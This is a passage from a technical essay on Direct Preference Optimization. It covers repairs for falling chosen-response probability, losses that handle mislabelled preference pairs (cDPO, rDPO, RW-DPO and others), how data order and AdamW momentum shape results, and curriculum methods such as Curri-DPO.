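| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
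| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Gating reverses the fall in the chosen responses' probability but produces a much smaller margin than DPO. IPO reaches the same margin as the first version of Gate-DPO with a fall of only 1.0, so much of the improvement over DPO may come from separating the responses less. Comparing Gate-DPO with an earlier DPO checkpoint at the same margin would show whether it does. The difference in margin matters for correcting rankings because an average gain of 14.5 would flip a pair with a reference margin of −10, but a gain of 8.5 would not.

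The need for a repair also depends on the model. On HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the chosen responses by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it raised them by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. Gate-DPO raised them in all eight combinations of model and dataset. In pairwise comparisons, gated versions of four losses beat the ungated versions 52% to 69% of the time, but these comparisons used only 30 prompts.

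Weakening the push on rejected responses may harm generalisation in ways these measurements don't capture. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines the effects of DPO's pushes on the chosen and rejected responses separately. The push on the rejected response had no clear effect on outputs like those in the training data, but later in training it influenced outputs unlike them. The paper suggests this may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

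## When the label is wrong rather than the model

The repairs discussed so far assume the labels are correct. But DPO gives a pair more weight the more negative its relative margin is, and a negative relative margin can mean that either the model or the label ranks the pair wrongly. If the label is wrong, the extra weight pushes the model harder towards the worse response. HyPO runs a similar risk on pairs with a negative reference margin.

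We call a pair disputed if its relative margin is negative, since the implicit reward is then higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one.

### Is the model or the label more likely to be wrong?

A single disputed pair doesn't show which side is wrong. Over many pairs, the answer depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, the implicit reward favours the better response on a share $q$ of pairs, and the two kinds of error are independent. The share of disputed pairs with a wrong label is then

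$$\frac{\varepsilon q}{\varepsilon q + (1-\varepsilon)(1-q)}$$

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Model right on 60% of pairs | Model right on 80% | Model right on 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 69% |

When the model and a label disagree, the label is more likely to be the wrong one only if the model is more accurate than the labels. If 20% of labels are wrong and the model ranks 60% of pairs correctly, the model is wrong in almost three quarters of the disagreements.

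The error rate of real labels is uncertain. For general datasets, Djuhera and colleagues found a range of agreement rates between labels and reward model, with 75% in the middle. At that rate, 25% of the labels would be wrong if the reward model were perfect, and about 14% if it were right 85% of the time and its mistakes were independent of those in the labels. Shared mistakes, such as those caused by a common bias toward long answers, would hide more wrong labels. Agreement was higher for a code dataset, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot.

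Labels can be wrong for different reasons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, careful raters sometimes pick the lower-reward response, and DPO's loss already allows for that. A flip is an additional error, such as a misread instruction, that reverses the label a rater would otherwise have given. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that one label per pair isn't enough to reliably tell these cases apart. Even if the true reward difference $\Delta r$ is known and the prior probability of a flip is one half, the best possible test for a flip errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|\Delta r|})$, which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. Identifying every flip among $n$ pairs requires reward differences of order $\log n$, or about 11 for 60,000 pairs, and careful raters would almost never disagree about pairs that far apart.

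Flips are usually less likely than in the theorem, which gives them equal odds. With a flip rate of 20%, a label that favors the worse response is a flip 40% of the time if the reward difference is 1, and 83% of the time if it is 3. Flips are even harder to identify during training, because the reward difference has to be estimated from the same labels.

### What DPO learns from a mixture of right and wrong labels

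If a share $p$ of a pair's labels favours one response, DPO's average push towards that response is proportional to $p - \sigma(\beta d)$, as derived earlier. Suppose that careful raters would all prefer it but each label flips with probability ε. Then $p = 1 - \varepsilon$, and the push stops at

$$\beta d = \log \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

At β = 0.1, this limits the relative margin to 22 with 10% of labels flipped, 14 with 20% and 8.5 with 30%. A pair with a reference margin of −10 would therefore end up correctly ranked with 20% flipped but not with 30%.

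Flips matter more when raters are divided. If 80% of raters prefer the better response and 20% of labels then flip, the observed share of labels favoring that response is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The optimal relative margin falls from 13.9 to 7.5, so the same pair stays wrongly ranked even at the optimum. Random flips make DPO move less far from the reference model, but they don't reverse the direction.

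Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the same comparison to a response with many opponents. Their Theorem 1 concerns two averages over the opponents that a response meets in the data: its true probability of winning, $P_w(y)$, and the probability $P_{w,\theta}(y)$ that the implicit reward predicts. To first order, one gradient step changes the response's implicit reward in proportion to

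$$\text{(how often } y \text{ appears)} \times \big(P_w(y) - P_{w,\theta}(y)\big)$$

DPO can lower the probability of a response that usually wins if the implicit reward predicts an even higher win rate. This result assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model without flips, but it also holds with flips if the observed win rate replaces the true one. If 20% of labels are flipped, a response that would otherwise win 95% of its comparisons wins 77% of them, and a DPO step lowers its probability once the predicted win rate is above 77%.

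For a finite dataset, Kim and colleagues replace the true win rate with the share of comparisons the response won. A response with only one comparison has a win rate of 1 or 0, so DPO keeps pushing the model toward the label without limit, whether or not the label is correct. The same happens whenever labels are unanimous.

This last conclusion depends on a strong simplification. In the theorem's formula, each response's probability changes only because of its own comparisons, but in a network the probabilities of similar responses change together. Kim and colleagues saw this after one training step on a single pair. Most other responses barely changed in probability, but one that resembled the chosen response became noticeably more probable. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less probable.

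Shared parameters also limit the damage from a mislabelled pair. If a network treats five similar pairs alike and one has the wrong label, the group behaves like one pair with $p = 0.8$. This protection weakens with repeated passes through the data, since a large network can learn to tell the five pairs apart and fit each label separately.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same probability ε, below one half, whatever the pair. They compare two losses that use this number. If $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, the DPO loss is $\ell(\beta d)$ for the label as given and $\ell(-\beta d)$ for the reversed label. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the two. Robust DPO (rDPO), their own loss, subtracts one from the other:

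$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\beta d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\beta d), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\beta d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\beta d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The loss for the given label contributes $\sigma(-\beta d)$ to the update weight, and the loss for the reversed label contributes $-\sigma(\beta d)$, which equals $\sigma(-\beta d) - 1$. Substituting these gives

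$$\begin{aligned} \text{cDPO:}\quad & (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta d) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta d) = \sigma(-\beta d) - \varepsilon \\ \text{rDPO:}\quad & \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta d)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \sigma(-\beta d) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} \end{aligned}$$

cDPO subtracts a constant from every pair's weight, while rDPO adds one. With ε = 0.2 and $\beta d = -2$, the weight is 0.881 under DPO, 0.681 under cDPO and 1.214 under rDPO. Neither correction brings the weight close to zero, although the implicit reward gives the pair's label a probability of only 12%.

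Unlike the other loss, cDPO aims to limit how far a single label can move the policy. Its weight reaches zero at $\beta d = \log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and turns negative beyond that. DPO would stop at the same point if the pair had many labels and a fifth of them were wrong. But if the data contain many labels for the pair, cDPO corrects for the wrong labels twice and stops at $\beta d = 0.75$.

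rDPO aims for the result that clean labels would give. If a share α of careful raters prefers a response and labels then flip at rate ε, the added constant cancels the effect of the flips on average, and the expected push is $\alpha - \sigma(\beta d)$. Chowdhury and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the loss: its average over the flips equals the DPO loss on the clean label.

This holds only on average. On a pair with one label, rDPO's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 for ε = 0.2, so a mislabelled pair keeps pushing the policy the wrong way at a substantial rate. The variance of the loss across possible flips is

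$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,(\beta d)^2$$

and so grows with the square of the margin. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the loss in reward compared with the optimal policy. Flips multiply the bound by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%.

Setting ε too high is also risky. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer a response and 10% of labels flip, so the observed share is 82%. If the developer sets ε to 0.2, rDPO's expected push is $1.03 - \sigma(\beta d)$, which is positive at every margin, so rDPO loses the finite optimum that DPO would have had. In practice nobody knows ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

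### Losses that put less weight on disputed pairs

A different approach is to treat strong disagreement as evidence against the label. The sigmoid loss described earlier, $\sigma(-\beta d)$, does this without estimating anything, because its weight falls as $\beta d$ moves away from zero. It also tolerates random flips, because the losses for the two possible labels always add up to one:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta d) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta d) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta d)$$

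Label flips at any rate below one half flatten the expected loss but don't move its minimum, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. The drawback is that the loss doesn't account for how strong a preference is. The expected push towards a response is positive at every margin, whether 51% or 99% of raters favour it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, multiply the DPO loss by a power of the probability that the implicit reward gives to the label. With $P = \sigma(\beta d)$, the loss and its update weight are

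$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}} = -P^{\gamma} \log P, \qquad \text{weight} = P^{\gamma}(1-P)(1 + \gamma \log P)$$

FocalPO's stated aim is to shift learning towards pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The paper describes the weight as a bell curve, highest for pairs with a margin near zero. But with γ = 0.05, the value used in the paper, the weight peaks near $\beta d = -2.25$, where the label has a probability of under 10%. The weight is 0.71 at $\beta d = -2$ and 0.47 at zero. FocalPO therefore still favours disputed pairs, but less strongly than DPO does. "Correctly" here refers to the relative margin, not the policy margin.

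Luo and colleagues estimate how reliable each label is. Their method, RW-DPO, gives every pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the label reports the true preference rather than its opposite. The probability of the observed label is then

$$w\,\sigma(\beta d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-\beta d)$$

With $w = 1$ this is DPO, with $w = \tfrac12$ the pair has no effect, and with a lower $w$ it pushes in the reverse direction. Differentiating the negative logarithm gives the update weight

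$$\frac{(2w-1)\,\sigma(\beta d)\,\sigma(-\beta d)}{w\,\sigma(\beta d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-\beta d)}$$

Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the reliabilities and the policy. A penalty on $-\log w$ keeps $w$ at exactly 1 for every pair whose implicit-reward margin is positive or only slightly negative. The penalty levels off, so it stays finite even for full reversal. Margins grow during training, so the method measures them in units of their typical spread across the dataset. In the language-model experiments, it starts to reduce $w$ when a margin is more than 0.85 units below zero.

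The table compares the weights, with ε set to 0.2 for cDPO and rDPO. The RW-DPO row uses the reliabilities from the first update, with a spread of 1.

| Loss | $\beta d = -4$ | $\beta d = -2$ | $\beta d = 0$ | $\beta d = 2$ | Weight at −2 relative to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 1.8 |
| cDPO | 0.782 | 0.681 | 0.300 | −0.081 | 2.3 |
| rDPO | 1.315 | 1.214 | 0.833 | 0.452 | 1.5 |
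| FocalPO | 0.642 | 0.708 | 0.466 | 0.118 | 1.5 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.4 |
| RW-DPO | 0.007 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.2 |

The last column matters most because AdamW largely cancels the gradient's overall scale. By that measure, cDPO emphasises disputed pairs more than DPO does and rDPO emphasises them less, which is the opposite of what the raw weights suggest.

All these differences are small when $\beta d$ is close to zero. FocalPO's experiments with a Mistral model use $\beta = 0.01$, so $\beta d = -2$ requires a relative margin $d$ of −200.

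### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss, rDPO, on film-review sentiment and on dialogues with an assistant. DPO got considerably worse when a large share of the labels were flipped, and rDPO held up better than DPO and cDPO.

Luo and colleagues ran a more recent comparison with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using three random seeds. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, trained for two epochs with β = 0.01, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A reward model compared each method's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means that the method matched DPO trained without flips. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes each label with its reversal in proportions that depend on the pair's margin.

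| Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO at every flip rate, and rDPO did better. This order matches the relative weights in the previous table, though cDPO's limit on the margin may also have held it back. The two methods that treat each pair separately lost nothing as flips increased. RW-DPO's apparent rise at 30% is within the noise, since the standard deviation across seeds there is 2.9 points.

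It is less clear that RW-DPO succeeded by finding the wrong labels. It assigned lower reliability to about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11–13% of the clean ones, so at most half of the pairs it flagged had flipped labels. PLC-DPO corrected flipped and clean pairs at the same rate, which is no better than chance, yet its win rates were just as high. Both methods also beat DPO on data with no flipped labels. Part of the benefit may come from handling errors already in UltraFeedback, or from limiting how far any single pair moves the policy.

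Random flips are also the easy case. Luo and colleagues simulated preferences that are a linear function of a few features and measured the angle between the estimated and true directions of preference. Under random flips, the angle was nearly the same for DPO (0.383 radians) and RW-DPO (0.378 radians). The flips mostly made DPO underestimate the strength of preferences, and RW-DPO's advantage was that it corrected this.

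When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, DPO's angle grew to 0.591. RW-DPO reduced it only to 0.566, compared with 0.153 for a model fitted to the correct labels. If raters consistently favour long answers, for example, the initial DPO fit acquires the same bias, so the labels that contradict it are often the correct ones. Luo and colleagues note that RW-DPO can stay close to the wrong direction it started from. Their consistency theorem assumes that the initial fit points in the right direction.

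RW-DPO did much better when flips occurred only on pairs with a large difference in reward. It found 95% of the flipped pairs while flagging 0.8% of the clean ones, and reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.092. The method therefore seems best suited to careless mistakes on easy comparisons.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied more realistic errors by collecting demonstrations and comparisons from small language models and from people with too little time. SFT on this unreliable supervision still improved the model somewhat, but DPO failed to improve it further. These errors tend to recur on the same kinds of question, so they are unlikely to cancel out across similar pairs as random flips do.

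### Are hard pairs mislabelled, or beyond the model?

A model can still disagree with a label after training even when the label is correct. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for the model. They split the data in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and measured its loss on the other half, repeating this with three different splits. A high average loss means that the model gets the pair wrong even after training on thousands of others.

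This difficulty is stable. Gao and colleagues also recorded how many training steps a model needed before the relative margin of a held-out pair stayed clearly positive. Pairs reached that point in much the same order across ten runs for each of four models, and that order had a correlation of about 0.93 with the order by loss.

Training on the difficult pairs made models worse. Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, keeps only the easiest half of UltraFeedback. The table compares its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with those of two remedies for wrong labels.

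| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DPO after reversing labels that a reward model disputes | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| cDPO with ε = 0.4 | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 24.9% |

To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they conclude that label noise is not the primary cause of the drop.

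That test is weaker than it looks. Reversing a group of labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. If 15% of all labels are wrong and all of them are in the hardest 40%, that group has an error rate of 37.5%, and reversing its labels raises the rate to 62.5%. The test also used a dataset that the paper describes as high quality, whereas the drop from difficult pairs was larger on UltraFeedback, which the paper notes contains mislabelled examples. The small gain from using a reward model to reverse labels is better evidence, because that method targets individual labels, although the reward model makes mistakes too. Near ties are a third explanation. A model learns little from two almost equally good responses, whichever is labelled as better, so reversing the label wouldn't help.

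Results by model size support the capacity explanation. When Qwen2.5 models were trained on increasing shares of the data, from easy to difficult, the best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for the one with 14 billion. If the hardest pairs were all mislabelled, the larger model should benefit no more from them than the smaller one. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model. Whatever the cause, Selective DPO produces a large gain, though some of the gain may reflect style, since the method tends to produce longer answers. On Mistral-7B, the score rose from 12.5% to 28.9% without the correction for length, a larger gain than with it.

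Liu and colleagues also found that emphasising disputed pairs hurts. A variant that multiplies the loss by $1-P$, and so favours these pairs, did worse than DPO. FocalPO did better than DPO, with a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% against 48.2% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 22.5% against 20.6% on a Mistral model. But the variant departs from DPO much more than FocalPO does. At $\beta d = 2$ the variant's weight is 0.028, less than a quarter of DPO's, so it may have done worse because it stopped learning too early from pairs it ranked correctly.

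### When disputed pairs are the most useful

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, reach the opposite conclusion for mathematics. Their method, SAGE, repeatedly scores pairs under the current policy and trains only on those with the highest scores. The score of one response is the squared slope of its loss divided by the curvature. If $P$ is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the correct classification of the response, this is

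$$\frac{(1-P)^2}{P(1-P)} = \frac{1-P}{P}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $r_c$ and $r_r$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the score of a pair is $e^{-r_c} + e^{r_r}$, divided by the total length. It is highest when the policy has moved away from the chosen response and towards the rejected one. SAGE thus selects many of the pairs that the sigmoid loss and RW-DPO would nearly ignore.

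SAGE raised the average score across eight mathematics benchmarks for all four Qwen models, compared with training on all 4,134 pairs. The average rose from 56.6% to 59.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 36.1% to 37.3% over five seeds for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Wu, Cai and colleagues attribute this to "stable confident errors", which combine a strong signal with low curvature. For a single response, the slope and the curvature both depend only on $P$, and their ratio always grows as $P$ falls, so these aren't separate properties. Choosing pairs by their current loss gave 36.3% in a single run of the smallest model, against 37.5% for SAGE. The difference must come from how SAGE combines the two responses, from its correction for length, or from its gradual change in the mix of difficulty, rather than from a separate measure of stability for each response.

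The labels are probably the main difference from the chat experiments. Wu, Cai and colleagues discarded pairs whose two responses had the same final answer, and when they generated new rejected responses they kept only those with a wrong answer. With ε close to zero, when the model disagrees with a label, the model is almost certainly wrong, however accurate it is overall. The pairs were also fairly easy to judge. A language model rated the difference between the two solutions as obvious in 73% of them.

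Down-weighting disputed pairs is most dangerous when the model's errors are concentrated in one area. In the invented example below, 15% of the labels are wrong on every topic. The model is right on 90% of pairs about familiar topics, but on only 10% of pairs about a topic where it has a misconception. The last column shows what happens if a developer discards every disputed pair.

| Topic | Share of pairs | Wrong labels before | Wrong labels after discarding disputed pairs |
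| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 80% | 15% | 2% |
| Misconception | 20% | 15% | 61% |
| All | 100% | 15% | 6% |

The labels look much cleaner overall after filtering, but on the topic where the model most needed correcting, most of the remaining labels now support its mistake. An average benchmark score could easily improve despite this.

Having a different model judge the labels can reduce this risk, since it is less likely to share the policy's misconceptions. Djuhera and colleagues did this when they built UltraMix, a selection from five open datasets that is 30% smaller than the best of the five and gives better results on key benchmarks. They found that filtering by the reward model's preference alone was not enough, so they combined it with ratings of prompt quality.

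Another option is to collect a second label only for pairs where the model and the label disagree. If 20% of labels are wrong and the model is right on 80% of pairs, the label on such a pair has a 50% chance of being wrong. If an independent second label agrees with the first, the chance that both are wrong is 20%, and the pair is a good candidate for full weight. If the two labels differ, they cancel out, and the best remaining guide is the model's ranking, which is right 80% of the time.

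## How the order of the data changes the result

The damage from a mislabelled pair also depends on when the policy trains on it. Reordering the data leaves every pair and its label unchanged, but it can change the result because preference training often makes a single pass through the data and stops well short of the loss's minimum. The order would make no difference if training always continued until the loss reached its only minimum.

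### One pair and its mislabelled copy

Suppose a dataset contains only a pair and a copy of it with the label reversed. We treat the scaled relative margin $u = \beta d$ as the only parameter, start it at zero, and take one plain gradient step of size η on each entry. The step on the correctly labeled entry changes $u$ by $+\eta\,\sigma(-u)$, and the step on the wrongly labeled one changes it by $-\eta\,\sigma(u)$.

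| Step size | Order | After the first update | Weight of the second update | After the second update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Correct label first | +0.5 | 0.622 | −0.122 |
| 1 | Correct label last | −0.5 | 0.622 | +0.122 |
| 0.1 | Correct label first | +0.05 | 0.512 | −0.00125 |
| 0.1 | Correct label last | −0.05 | 0.512 | +0.00125 |

The policy ends up favoring the later label each time, because the first update moves it toward the opposite ranking and so raises the second label's weight. The main parts of the two updates, $+\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$, cancel, leaving only the effect of the change in the second weight. The first update moves $u$ by $\eta/2$, and the sigmoid has a slope of ¼ at zero, so the second weight grows by about $\eta/8$ and the second update by about $\eta^2/8$. A step size ten times smaller therefore shrinks the effect by a factor of about a hundred.

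The same holds for any two examples A and B under plain gradient descent. If $g$ is the gradient of an example's loss and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, training on A and then B ends at a point that differs from the reverse order by approximately

$$\eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

The learning rates in fine-tuning are small, so this formula suggests that a developer can mostly ignore the order.

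### Optimizer memory makes the effect larger

Language models are usually trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, called a momentum buffer, and another of their squares, which it uses to scale the step for each parameter. In June 2026, Sweeney proved in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that this memory of past gradients makes the effect of data order proportional to the learning rate η instead of η².

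Momentum alone can explain this. At each step, the momentum buffer keeps a fraction μ of its contents and adds $(1-\mu)$ times the new gradient, and the parameters move by η times the result. With μ = 0.9 and an initially empty buffer, the first of two gradients has a weight of 0.1 at the first step and 0.09 at the second, while the second gradient has a weight of only 0.1. In the example above with η = 0.1, training on the correct label first now gives a final margin of +0.0045 instead of −0.00125, which favors the earlier label. Reducing η to 0.01 makes this margin only ten times smaller, at +0.00045.

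Sweeney's proof generalises this argument. Over a fixed number of steps, the parameters move by an amount proportional to η, so the gradients also change by an amount proportional to η, which alters the endpoint only at order η². To first order one can therefore freeze the gradients and just follow the optimizer's memory as it processes them. Under plain gradient descent every frozen gradient counts fully wherever it occurs, and two orders of the same examples give the same sum. With momentum, the gradient at position $r$ of $K$ has the weight

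$$1 - \mu^{K-r+1}$$

Each gradient's weight depends on its position, however small the learning rate η is, because the momentum buffer decays by the same factor at every step. Over 16 AdamW steps with μ = 0.9, the weight falls from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last. The two data orders therefore give results that differ to first order in η, unless the weighted gradients cancel.

Sweeney tested this on Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. Each test trained on a block of updates from one domain and then a block from another, and compared the result with that of the reverse order, over a range of learning rates η. On Pythia-1B, the difference grew as η^1.988 with plain gradient descent and as η^0.998 with momentum. When Sweeney lengthened the momentum buffer's memory in inverse proportion to η, the exponent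 returned to 1.960. This control is convincing because it changed only how fast the buffer forgets relative to the learning rate.

A first-order effect in a short window may not be large over a whole run. According to the formula, in a run of 480 steps with μ = 0.9, every gradient except the last 43 has a weight above 0.99. The late gradients count for less only because part of their contribution is still in the buffer when training stops. In the two-step example, letting the buffer empty afterwards would change the margin from +0.0045 to −0.0001. AdamW usually averages squared gradients over many more steps, which may make order effects last longer. Sweeney restricts the theory to short windows and points out that independent shuffling can average out the effect across windows, while a consistent order can let it build up.

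Complete runs of 512 AdamW steps provide more practical evidence. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code, split 50/50 and 70/30, with 25 shuffles of each, and compared the resulting models' losses on held-out text. The fourth column of the table below shows how often the measured difference changed sign when each mixture had only one shuffle. The last column uses Sweeney's formula to estimate how many runs per mixture would detect the mean difference with 80% power. The formula is about $15.7\,(\sigma_{\text{ord}}/\Delta)^2$, where Δ is the difference and $\sigma_{\text{ord}}$ is the standard deviation across shuffles.

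| Learning rate | Mean difference in loss | Standard deviation across shuffles | Sign changes | Runs needed per mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00005 | +0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | 174 |

When the learning rate grows four times, the standard deviation grows 3.8 times. This fits a first-order effect much better than a second-order one, which would give 16 times. The differences in loss are tiny, so the two mixtures are nearly equivalent here, but a developer who ran each once at the highest learning rate would have been almost as likely to prefer one as the other.

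None of Sweeney's main experiments use a preference loss. But the theorem isn't specific to next-token prediction, and DPO with AdamW should meet its conditions as well as SFT does. The size of the noise may differ, because it depends on how much gradients vary between examples, and they may vary more or less between preference pairs than between passages of mathematics and code.

### Early pairs change the weight of later ones

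Order also matters in DPO because the update weight depends on the relative margin that earlier pairs have produced. A larger version of the first example gives a rough idea of the size of these effects. Suppose a network treats 100 similar pairs as one, so they share a single value of $u$, and 20 of them have the wrong label. The policy trains on each pair once with plain gradient descent. The table gives the approximate final $u$ for a constant step size of 0.1 and for a step size that falls linearly from 0.2 to zero, which has the same average.

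| Order | Constant step size | Step size decaying to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels first | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong labels last | 0.4 | 1.8 |

With a constant step size, wrong labels do the most damage when they come last. By then the 80 correct labels have raised $u$ to about 1.95, so a wrong label has a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.50 at the start of training. If every pair had the same constant weight, as under a hinge loss that hasn't reached its threshold, all three orders would produce the same final $u$.

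Learning-rate decay reverses the result. The wrong labels still have a high weight at the end, but the steps are so small that this hardly matters. The small steps also shrink late corrections of genuine mistakes. Under linear decay, the average step size over the first tenth of training is 19 times that over the last tenth. This effect is first order even without momentum, because the two updates of the original example no longer cancel when their step sizes differ.

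When β is small, the weights DPO gives to examples stay close to one half, so the order of the data affects the result much more through the learning rate than through the weights.

The weights also affect correctly labelled pairs. If many early pairs have a longer chosen response, the policy learns to favour longer responses. Later pairs then start with a weight below one half if the chosen response is longer, and above one half if it is shorter.

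### Easy pairs first

A curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the training data, usually from easy examples to hard ones. Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) used an early version for preference training in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*. They built pairs from the responses of models of different strengths, such as InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and started with the easier pairs. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies the same idea to models that generate images from text. A reward model ranks the images for a prompt, and training moves from pairs far apart in the ranking to pairs close together.

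The best-known curriculum for language models is Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. For each prompt, a judge ranks four responses from $R_1$ (best) to $R_4$ (worst). The chosen response is always $R_1$. The rejected response is $R_4$ in the first stage of training, $R_3$ in the second and $R_2$ in the third, so the gap in quality shrinks. After each stage, the current policy becomes the reference model for the next.

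With Zephyr-7B, Curri-DPO scored 7.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a language model grades. Its win rates were 90.7% on the Vicuna test set, 87.1% on WizardLM and 87.9% on UltraFeedback, with gains of up to 7.5% over standard DPO.

This improvement can't all be attributed to the order of the data, because Curri-DPO also trains on three pairs per prompt and changes its reference model during training, while the standard DPO in that comparison uses one pair per prompt and a fixed reference model. A test of the order alone would train on all three pairs per prompt in random order, with the same reference updates at the same points.

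The reference updates matter a lot in theory. DPO's optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. If the labels in all stages follow the same rewards and each stage reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ stages is

$$\pi^{(k)}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three stages at β = 0.1 thus have the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.033. For the earlier pair, with a reference margin of −10 and 60% agreement among raters, the optimal policy margin is −5.9 after one stage, −1.9 after two and +2.2 after three. Real stages stop long before their optimum, but some of the gain from Curri-DPO could come from a weaker constraint keeping the model close to its starting point, which a developer can get more simply by lowering β.

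Changing the reference model also removes one of the ways order matters. At the start of each stage, the relative margin returns to zero and every pair's weight returns to one half. In the example with 80 correct and 20 wrong labels, if the step size is constant, changing the reference model between the two blocks makes the scaled policy margin rise by 1.2 in either order. What the policy learned from the easy pairs then affects later stages only through the gradients of the log-probabilities.

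### What counts as easy

Curri-DPO ranks difficulty only within a prompt. Suppose the four responses to one prompt have quality scores of 9, 5, 3 and 1, and those to another have 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5. Training reaches the second prompt's easy pair (8 and 6.5) two stages before the first prompt's hard pair (9 and 5), even though the easy pair has a gap of only 1.5 and the hard pair has a gap of 4. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) keeps Curri-DPO's staged reference updates but places all pairs on one difficulty scale. This scale depends on the model, so a pair can be easy for one model and hard for another. The paper also adapts a method from machine translation that controls how quickly harder examples enter the training data.

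Even a common scale of quality gaps doesn't account for the complexity of the prompt. If each prompt has one obviously wrong response, the two responses to a difficult proof can be as easy to tell apart as the two responses to a simple sum, but a model may learn much less from the pair about the proof. A two-dimensional curriculum therefore sorts pairs by both the complexity of the prompt and how distinguishable the responses are. The developer then has to decide whether a simple prompt with two close responses should come before or after a complex prompt with two very different ones.

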